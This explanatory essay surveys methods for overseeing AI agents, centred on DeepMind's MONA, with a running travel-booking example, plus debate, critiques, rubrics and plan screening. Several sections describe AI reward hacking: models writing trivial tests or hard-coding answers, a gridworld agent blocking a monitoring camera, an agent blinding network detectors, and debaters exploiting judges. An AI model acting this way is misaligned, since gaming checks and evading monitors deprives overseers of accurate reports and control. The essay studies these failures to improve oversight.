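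The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. Both versions improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test and was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which added another 0.016 points to its score. Later the model wrote programs that always returned the same value.

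The model trained with MONA wrote a program that actually sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the other model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen, so a developer who looked only at training reward would have chosen the model that was worse at programming.

The task was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement during training. They believe this instruction affected how the model explored and learned.

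Filan questioned why MONA worked here. Trivial tests can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks, and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner replied that the grader probably also scored fuller tests slightly higher, although it wasn't instructed to. The researchers didn't test a grader that scored only correctness. Lindner considers the grader they used a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't judge tests fully but finds ten identical ones strange. Both training methods used this grader, so the difference in their results still comes from the objective. But the experiment supports MONA only where the rater at least slightly prefers honest preparation to preparation for a hack.

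### An agent that blocks the camera

The second experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other in undetected and then push in the blocking box too. If the honest solution takes 8 moves and the hack takes 25, the honest agent earns 0.92 points and the hacking agent earns 1.75.

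To set the approval ratings, the researchers computed a well-behaved agent that pushes in only one box. They rated each move by how much reward that agent would collect if it took over afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help an agent that pushes in only one box, so the move earns no extra approval.

The researchers then varied how many moves ahead the agent was trained to optimize, from one (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, optimizing one move ahead was enough for the agent to learn the task honestly. The agent began to hack once the horizon was long enough for training to connect blocking the camera with the second box.

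They also added random errors to the approval. An agent that looked only one move ahead then did the task less reliably, but looking further ahead made up for this. Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval, a horizon of roughly five to 15 moves still produced good behaviour. Noise increases the number of moves the agent must consider to do better than its rater, but barely changes the number it needs to discover the hack. The safe range therefore starts at a longer horizon and ends at about the same one. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the safe range extended to longer horizons.

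Without approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the theory that a short horizon makes the agent safe and approval makes it competent.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from DeepMind's released results for a version in which a neural network learned the task. The agent hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA. It behaved as intended 7.7% of the time under ordinary training and 99.9% under MONA. DeepMind's researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already hacked every time, and it unlearned the hack. MONA therefore did more than keep the agent from discovering the camera trick.

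The approval in these runs came from a perfect calculation, which no human rater could supply. Heath replaced it with learned approval. One predictor estimated the chance that the agent would do the task as intended, another estimated the chance that it would hack, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It may have had too little training, which is also Heath's interpretation, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's. The predictor of hacking needed examples that someone had labelled as hacks, so the experiment didn't test hacks that raters can't recognise.

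DeepMind's researchers added only random errors to the approval. Lindner agreed with Filan that a systematic bias could do more harm if it favoured preparations for a hack. He doubts this is common but calls it an open question. Maria's failure to notice tight connections is a less dangerous bias, because it leads her to reward a bad booking but doesn't help the assistant deceive her later.

### Approval that depends on results

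A developer who wants approval to be more accurate than a person's forecast may let the plan run and rate it by its results. *MONA* tested this in a third experiment, in which a language model wrote a summary and then made a decision from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide forbidden information in the summary, but the MONA method did not. When the researchers rated each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model again learned to hide information. It adjusted the tone of its summaries in a way that influenced the fixed copy.

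The agent gained nothing from its own later steps here, because another model made the decision. But the approval reflected only that the decision scored well, not why. The same can happen with other ways of producing approval, and the table gives four that lie between a rater who asks "could I finish the job from here?" and a rater whose approval reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning.

| How the rater arrives at the approval | What can still go wrong |
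|---|---|
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The rater rejects good steps whose purpose isn't clear |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will score well and bet on it without reporting the hack |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the rater into completing the hack |
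| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except for anything the simulation leaves out |

The researchers expect the rater's own prediction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main language-model experiments. In training, the rater could spend far longer forecasting the results of a step than would be practical in use, and the paper even suggests commissioning a research project.

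### What foresight costs

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its rater can't understand. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates how much is lost by rating plans before the results are known. When Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, returned to the board and saw the move, he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators partly understood it. Filan thinks some opening moves that Go programs have introduced are better examples, because people see their merit only after following the game for another ten moves or so. A rater who could look ten moves ahead might approve of those too. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to find out how far it could surpass its rater. Lindner liked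 the idea, but neither reported any results.

An agent trained this way can do better than its rater. Suppose the approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after taking over from the agent. If the expert's usual move leads to a win 60% of the time and another move would lead to a win 65% of the time, the agent picks the other move. It can make such improvements at every step, and the researchers prove that it will earn at least as much reward on average as an agent that imitates the expert perfectly. If the approval instead forecasts the results of the best possible play, MONA finds the best policy. The agent is therefore limited by its rater's skill at judging steps rather than performing them. Lindner, who often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of, expects this to leave a lot of room for improvement.

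MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. The model in the programming experiment sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. Lindner says RLHF is already a form of MONA when training rewards one response at a time, so MONA doesn't fix the sycophancy of models trained with RLHF.

A developer can choose how much work counts as one step. An agent that works for a day could receive a rating each hour. Shorter steps give it less opportunity to hide something, but the rater has to judge more of them and can tell less from each one about how the day's work will turn out. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover.

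In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could probably still detect and correct their reward hacking, so MONA wasn't worth the loss of useful strategies. The researchers recommended more monitoring first, but warned against training an agent on a monitor's verdicts with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent might learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour. They developed MONA for later systems whose reward hacking people might not be able to detect or correct.

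### A rater who imagines the wrong future

In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. To rate a step, a person imagines where it will lead and judges that result. If they wrongly judge the result to be good, they will approve the first step towards a bad outcome. Filan gives the example of an agent writing a book. The rater reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished work, which will contain pro-AI propaganda. The rater doesn't recognise the propaganda, or notices only that the book will sell, and rates the paragraph highly. The agent learns to begin such books even though its training rewarded it only for the paragraph.

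Maria could make the same mistake. She might foresee that a trip with a deferred charge will look cheap when she checks her statement, and conclude that she will be pleased with it. If this raised her approval of deferring the charge from 0.5 to 0.8, MONA would train the assistant to defer it.

Lindner accepts that a policy of this kind could be the best one under MONA's objective, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training changes an agent gradually, by reinforcing steps that get slightly more approval than the alternatives. Preparations for a hack usually look odd, so they should get slightly less. Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story about an agent that makes chemicals. One batch happens to make its rater a little woozy and content. The rater foresees feeling content and approves, which encourages stronger batches. Each change gets more approval than the last,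 so gradual training would lead to the bad result. Lindner knew of no reason why this couldn't happen and said the question was how likely it was.

They agreed that a rater is in danger of wrongly approving a step when they can predict its good-looking result but not how the agent will bring it about. A rater who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick behind it will disapprove. Filan suggests that a rater could make this mistake when an agent sets up a company, because the rater can predict that the company will seek profits but not what it will do to get them.

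In the gridworld experiment, the approval was at the safe, ignorant end because it was based on a well-behaved agent that would never use a blocked camera. The approval based on another model's decisions was in the middle zone, and the hack returned. Lindner's estimate that raters are rarely in this zone may be right for people judging by themselves, but better forecasting tools could move them into it.

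Ngo also thought that foresight asks too much of the rater. If an agent sends an email, a rater who uses foresight has to judge it at once, without waiting for the reply as a rater who uses hindsight could. A defender of short-sighted training answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, since developers can't wait a century for the results of one action. The defender also proposed recording everything the agent does and then rating each step separately. Ngo replied that this would bring the manipulation back, because if the agent's steps fooled the rater about the final result, the rater would approve of every step that led there.

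Another participant in that discussion argued that a dangerous plan would need approval at many steps. If each of ten steps had an independent 50% chance of approval, all ten would pass about one time in a thousand. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't independent, because the rater judges every step by the same imagined outcome. If one mistaken belief determines all ten ratings and the rater has a 50% chance of holding it, the whole plan passes half the time.

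### Approving what worked before

A rater who never waits for results still knows how similar actions have turned out before. Christiano and some of his readers disagreed about whether this experience is safe to use. He described an action that works well for reasons nobody can easily discover. A reader asked why the rater couldn't just see that it works and approve it.

Christiano answered that the agent may then know something the rater doesn't. Suppose a company trains an agent to protect its network and rewards it whenever the detectors show no attack. Training may favour actions that blind the detectors. The record will show no attacks after these actions, so a rater who relies on it will keep approving them.

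Ignoring experience also has a drawback. If an agent could learn from past data that an action helps, but the rater can't tell that it does, the agent gets no credit for using that knowledge. Christiano concluded that reasoning from past success is too important to leave out and that it brings the risks of hindsight into foresight ratings.

The reader suggested giving the rater access to the agent's training data. Christiano thought this might help, but saw no guarantee that a person would learn as much from the data as the agent had. The reader also objected that people acting for themselves run the same risk, since someone who tries many security measures could settle on one that merely disables the alarm. Christiano had already acknowledged that people can be unlucky in this way, and that any very powerful search for actions that seem to work is dangerous for the same reason. A training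 process that tries millions of actions is such a search, so it is far more likely than a person to find one that disables the alarm.

### The case for hindsight

Single-step errors are the strongest reason to let raters see results. *RLHS* (2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which raters see a simulated future before they rate a model's advice. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge the advice as soon as they receive it, when a confident recommendation and a correct one may look the same. If Maria saw a simulation in which she missed the ceremony, she wouldn't rate the journey 0.8.

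The researchers tested the method in simulations and in experiments with people, on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant. Users did significantly better with this method than with standard RLHF on immediate feedback, and they remained highly satisfied. The researchers also found evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. They acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture events that unfold in several complicated stages.

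The quality of a simulation depends on the information it uses. Maria would rate the journey about 0.1 if the simulation included the unannounced engineering work, and about 0.4 if it included only the published timetable. Even 0.4 would be a large improvement on 0.8.

*MONA* describes hindsight as a remedy for sycophancy that could make multi-step hacks worse. For future systems with abilities far beyond people's, it expects foresight ratings, combined with separate help for judging each step, to be safer. The two sets of experiments are compatible. A consultant gives advice that the user acts on, so a simulated result exposes bad advice. The agents in the *MONA* experiments took an earlier step that changed how someone would judge a later one, and waiting for the result rewarded that earlier step.

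Counting a rater's mistakes before training can therefore be misleading. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 trips fail for reasons Maria couldn't have foreseen, and that on two others the assistant defers the charge to hide an expensive ticket. Foresight ratings would wrongly reward the 10 failures, while hindsight ratings would wrongly reward only the two hidden charges. But the assistant gains nothing by causing more unforeseeable failures, whereas it gains under hindsight ratings whenever it defers a charge. After enough training with hindsight, it might defer the charge on all 100 trips.

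Maria could reduce this risk by waiting for results only when the assistant can't disguise them. She can safely wait to see whether she reaches the ceremony on time, because the assistant can't control when the train arrives. But it can control when the charge appears on her statement, so she should judge the payment method before the assistant books.

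## Giving the rater help

Maria can judge a deferred charge in advance only if she understands what her assistant could do with it. More generally, to rate a plan well, the rater has to know what the agent knows about it, a problem Christiano calls informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this formally. An agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives A the reward B(y), hoping to get outputs with a high true value, U(y). If A can't predict how B(y) will differ from U(y), its best way to earn a high reward is to make U(y) as high as it can.

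A rater who is cleverer than the agent may still be unable to judge its work. Suppose the agent, A, solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in only part of its grid. The rater, B, is the better solver, but most of the solutions B finds don't match A's entries, so B can't tell whether those entries belong to a complete solution. Or suppose B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't detect such messages. B can't give pictures without messages a higher score, so A gains nothing by leaving the messages out.

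A can solve the Sudoku problem by showing the rest of its grid, and B can easily reward it for that. The cat pictures are harder. Anyone who found a hidden message could point to it, but no short proof shows that a picture hides nothing. Most real plans have arguments for and against them, so the rater needs some way to bring out both.

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers rewarding an agent with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. He points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. If Maria's assistant gets 0.8 for keeping quiet about the tight connection, and 0.4 plus a bonus of 0.3 for explaining it, it will keep quiet. A bonus above 0.4 would change that, but the assistant also chooses the plan, so a large bonus encourages plans that give it a lot to explain.

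B could also read A's reasoning, but would have to understand how A thinks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a later form of the problem, in which a model predicts what cameras will record and a planner searches for futures that look good on camera. The model may contain information that a plan involves tampering with the cameras, even though the predicted recording looks fine.

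Christiano's ideas for strengthening Hugh include giving him more time, computers and assistants and, most ambitiously, using the agents themselves. On Arbital, he suggests that Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh rates plans, help him define a better overseer, or act as the overseer of a more capable successor. The agent and the overseer would then improve together, as long as each overseer approves of a stronger one and can recognise a real improvement.

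### Breaking a plan into parts

The simplest way to help the rater is to ask smaller questions. Maria's assistant could ask whether she accepts a seven-minute connection, a non-refundable ticket, and the arrival time if she misses the second train, instead of asking whether the journey is good. She would no longer have to notice the connection herself.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests this kind of review. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Participants checked debt cases against seven requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, with or without an AI assistant. With help, their precision (how often a positive finding was right) rose or stayed the same for all seven requirements, and their recall (the share of true cases they found) rose or stayed the same for six.

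Accuracy rose most where the assistant alone was much more accurate than unaided people, as with the debtor's address. Participants who had the assistant didn't reject many more valid cases. But people without the assistant judged the same requirements, so the experiment measures the benefit of the assistant, not of dividing the judgment into parts.

The law lists the requirements for a debt case, but someone has to decide how to divide a new plan into parts. The plan's worst flaw may be in how those parts fit together. Maria's two trains may each be punctual and comfortable but leave her too little time to change between them. Small risks also add up. If a plan has five steps that are each 90% likely to work, a rater might reasonably approve every step, but the whole plan will work only 59% of the time if the failures are independent.

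People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore uses two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, up to 15% of false claims could be accepted. Asking more questions about a plan makes each question easier, but gives a tired rater more chances to make a mistake.

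### Written critiques

A critique gives the rater more help. A second model lists possible faults in the plan, and the rater decides whether they are real. Maria may not notice the short connection herself, but if the critique lists it, she can look up the next train in a minute.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a model's assessment help people. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

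The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Raters did best when they saw search results and quoted evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the evidence did about as well as unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but raters did significantly worse than those without help when it was wrong. Overall, the fuller explanation brought no significant gain.

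The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved ratings of the 280 difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to make ratings worse.

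Critiques can also change ratings without making them more accurate. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed 60 AI-generated video advertisements. The majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see AI judges' findings, while reviewers did so in 26% of scenes on average when the findings were hidden. A majority verdict and an average aren't exactly comparable, and neither figure shows which marks were correct. Some of the "human" marks also came from the AI judges, because reviewers could copy a finding into their own mark by giving it a thumbs-up.

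Reviews took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. At those speeds, raters given the findings would complete about 30% fewer reviews in the same working hours. Jain and colleagues' raters also worked more slowly in the rounds with assistance, but they were rating harder sentences, so the assistance may not have been the cause.

Raters who read the same critique may agree because of it, so their agreement is no sign of reliability, just as it isn't when tired raters share a bias. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who read one AI critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the average hardly changed while most of the disagreement disappeared.

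It is also unclear how much a person adds to a capable critic's review. According to Jain and colleagues, a model called CriticGPT reviewed work better than individual people did, but people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Debate before a human judge

A single critic can mislead a rater who has nobody else to ask. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so debate is one way to bring out the arguments against a plan. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer, right or wrong, and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many human errors in consultancy happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

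*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested both methods with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, for example that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic airline market or that it only supported early research. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

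| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but some people who gave up a false belief may have started guessing. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so this would raise a score of 41.3% towards 50% even if the debate taught them nothing. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups that small, the nine-point difference between the two after the session could be chance.

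The consultant also had to defend the wrong statement in half the cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that this can make consultancy look worse than it is, because a model free to choose might not have defended the wrong statement.

Voting gave the best results, but it requires several people to read each debate. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of individual answers were correct before it and 62.2% after. People were more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who kept only those would need between three and four judgements for each usable one. A full debate of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read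 at 240 words a minute, so each usable rating would require about nine minutes of reading.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Jain and colleagues tried a brief version of debate, in which raters saw one AI report arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Showing both reports didn't improve accuracy on the difficult sentences, but it avoided the over-reliance that a single report caused.

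Training debaters to win could teach them to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 results on training with debate. Wells and colleagues found that it made models more accurate in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit their AI judge. Kenton and colleagues found that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. When the judges had no induced false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Evidence that debate helps people therefore doesn't justify using it with an automated judge.

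### Rubrics for research plans

A rubric lets a person or model decide what a good plan needs before grading starts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to write research plans.

The training material came from published papers. For each paper, one AI model wrote a research goal and a list of features that a valid plan must have, and another chose the ten best features. The agent being trained received only the goal. A fixed copy of the original Qwen model graded the agent's plans, using the ten features as a rubric, along with a reference solution drawn from the paper. This partly reverses the problem of informed oversight, because the grader has information that the agent lacks.

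The grader also checked each relevant part of a plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violation. The reward was

reward = satisfied items / all items − 1 if the plan broke the format rules

so a plan that satisfied seven items out of ten earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeded the limit of 750 words. The researchers added the limit because longer plans tended to satisfy more items and AI graders tend to favour length.

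Human experts took part only at the end, when 25 machine-learning researchers compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts made the comparison for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted each time, for a total of 225 hours. At that pace of two plans every 45 minutes, grading eight plans once for each of the 6,872 machine-learning goals in the training set would have taken about 20,600 hours.

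The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They usually found its plans more thorough and better matched to the requirements. But they preferred its plans in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated.

The grader's scores had encouraged this. As training went on, its scores for cost and effort improved, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, rated the plans as less efficient. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall score also kept rising without a matching rise in Sonnet 4's. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have earned them undeservedly high scores from the grader. Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of this over-optimisation by using the model from step 100.

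Experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. The grader still had to decide whether a plan met them, and a rubric can't reward a good idea that its author didn't think of. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the final check was a foresight rating. It is good evidence that experts preferred the plans, but weaker evidence that the plans would produce better research.

Goel and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models would need human experts for the monitoring too, because they would have no stronger model to reveal the grader's mistakes.

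### Choosing which plans a person reads

Developers can also use a model to choose which plans a person should review. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, 20 of them are bad, and a reviewer can read 50. If the reviewer chooses at random, the 50 will contain one bad plan on average (50 × 20/1,000), and there is a 35% chance they will contain none.

Now suppose a screening model flags 80% of bad plans and mistakenly flags 10% of good ones. It flags 16 bad plans and 98 good ones, 114 in all. If the reviewer reads 50 of these at random, they will see 50 × 16/114, or about seven bad plans. The result depends heavily on false alarms:

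| How the reviewer chooses 50 plans | Bad plans among them, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1.0 |
| From flagged plans, with 20% of good plans flagged | 3.8 |
| From flagged plans, with 10% of good plans flagged | 7.0 |
| From flagged plans, with 5% of good plans flagged | 12.3 |

The screener's overall accuracy does not reflect this benefit. The version with 10% false alarms classifies 89.8% of the plans correctly, whereas a useless screener that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly.

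The reviewer also has to recognise a bad plan after opening it. If they recognise half, they will catch 3.5 of the seven on average, compared with 0.5 if they chose plans at random. In training, the developer can discard the other 64 flagged plans unread, which removes nine more bad plans but also 55 good ones. The four bad plans that the screener missed will stay in the data.

In Jain and colleagues' study with real people, the AI rater correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, people did better, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using the human votes for those 280 and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing the human raters the quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

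Both combinations used human ratings for only about 15% of the sentences, but most of the remaining errors were among the rest. The figures imply that the AI rater was confidently wrong about 125 sentences, roughly three quarters of the errors left under the best method. Unaided people had rated those sentences too, but the combined method didn't use their ratings where the AI rater was confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a similar rule, accepting a model's verdict when it is confident and escalating the case when it isn't, so it too depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

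A developer can look for such errors by having the reviewer read a random sample of unflagged plans. In the example, using 10 of the 50 readings for this would reduce the number of bad plans found among the flagged ones from 7.0 to 5.6. Only four of the 886 unflagged plans are bad, so at first the reviewer would find about one bad plan among them every 22 batches.

These random readings become more valuable if the agent learns to get past the screener. Suppose it still writes 20 bad plans per thousand, but the screener now flags only 20% of them. A bad plan would now turn up in the random readings about once every six batches, which would expose the problem. Without those readings, the change might look like an improvement, because the number of flagged plans would fall from 114 to 102.

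### Whose approval the agent learns

In Goel and colleagues' training, a fixed copy of Qwen rather than a person rated the agent's plans. People influenced the agent through the papers behind the rubrics, the general guidelines and the choice of which version to keep. Even when a person gives the final rating, as in the advertising reviews, a large part of it may come from a model.

Delegating judgements matters less when they concern facts. A model that checks railway notices can judge better than Maria whether her train will run. But whether she would accept a longer journey to save money depends on her, and her answer may change. Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to remain involved partly because they are right by definition about their own preferences.

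To check whether a grader still agrees with its users, a developer needs ratings from people who haven't seen the grader's verdicts. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) is a useful example. Three people marked whether AI responses met each item on a rubric. They saw the responses in random order, without the names of the systems or the AI judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority on 89.3% of the 1,152 items, and the people agreed with one another on 89.8%. Agreement between people is a realistic standard for a grader, because it can't agree with all three raters when they disagree with one another.

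The match was much weaker for Goel and colleagues' research plans. A jury of three leading models agreed with the human experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, this corresponds to about 65%. Goel and colleagues consider the jury noisy on individual plans but useful for comparing models across many plans.

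The developer should also compare the reasons for the ratings. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with those of 50 human participants (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). But the judge identified only 63% of the desired behaviours that a majority of people saw in the responses, and 24% of the behaviours it reported were not seen by a majority. Two graders can give similar scores for different reasons, and training may then reward features that only one of them values.

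A second model can't replace the human sample. *JEV-as-a-Judge* warns that an AI rater may share the failings of the judges it checks, even if it agrees with a human annotator. More copies of the same judge may not help either. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels whose majority began with the correct general belief.

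Like the ratings, this check has to continue during training and use the agent's latest plans. A developer would need about 100 human ratings in each period to distinguish a drop in agreement from 90% to 80% from chance, using the same threshold as before. At ten minutes a plan, that is about 17 hours of rating per period. Christiano similarly recommends that, for high-stakes decisions, Arthur should sometimes have to ask the real Hugh even when he thinks he knows the answer, so that Hugh can correct him if he is wrong.

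Regular checks matter even more if each agent oversees its successor. Suppose each new overseer reverses a random 5% of its predecessor's yes-or-no verdicts. After ten steps, the last overseer would agree with the original person only 67% of the time. The developer would therefore have to compare every overseer with that person, not just with its predecessor.

A disagreement between Maria and the grader doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the grader has found the railway's engineering notice, it may give her journey 0.1 while she gives it 0.8. The developer could show her the grader's explanation and ask her to rate the journey again, but Jain and colleagues' raters often followed explanations that were wrong. It would be safer to show her only the notice. If she then lowers her rating, the grader's was probably closer to what she wanted. This test wouldn't work for a plan whose flaws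 she couldn't recognise even with the evidence, and the developer would then have no direct way to tell whether the grader was still rating plans as she would want.
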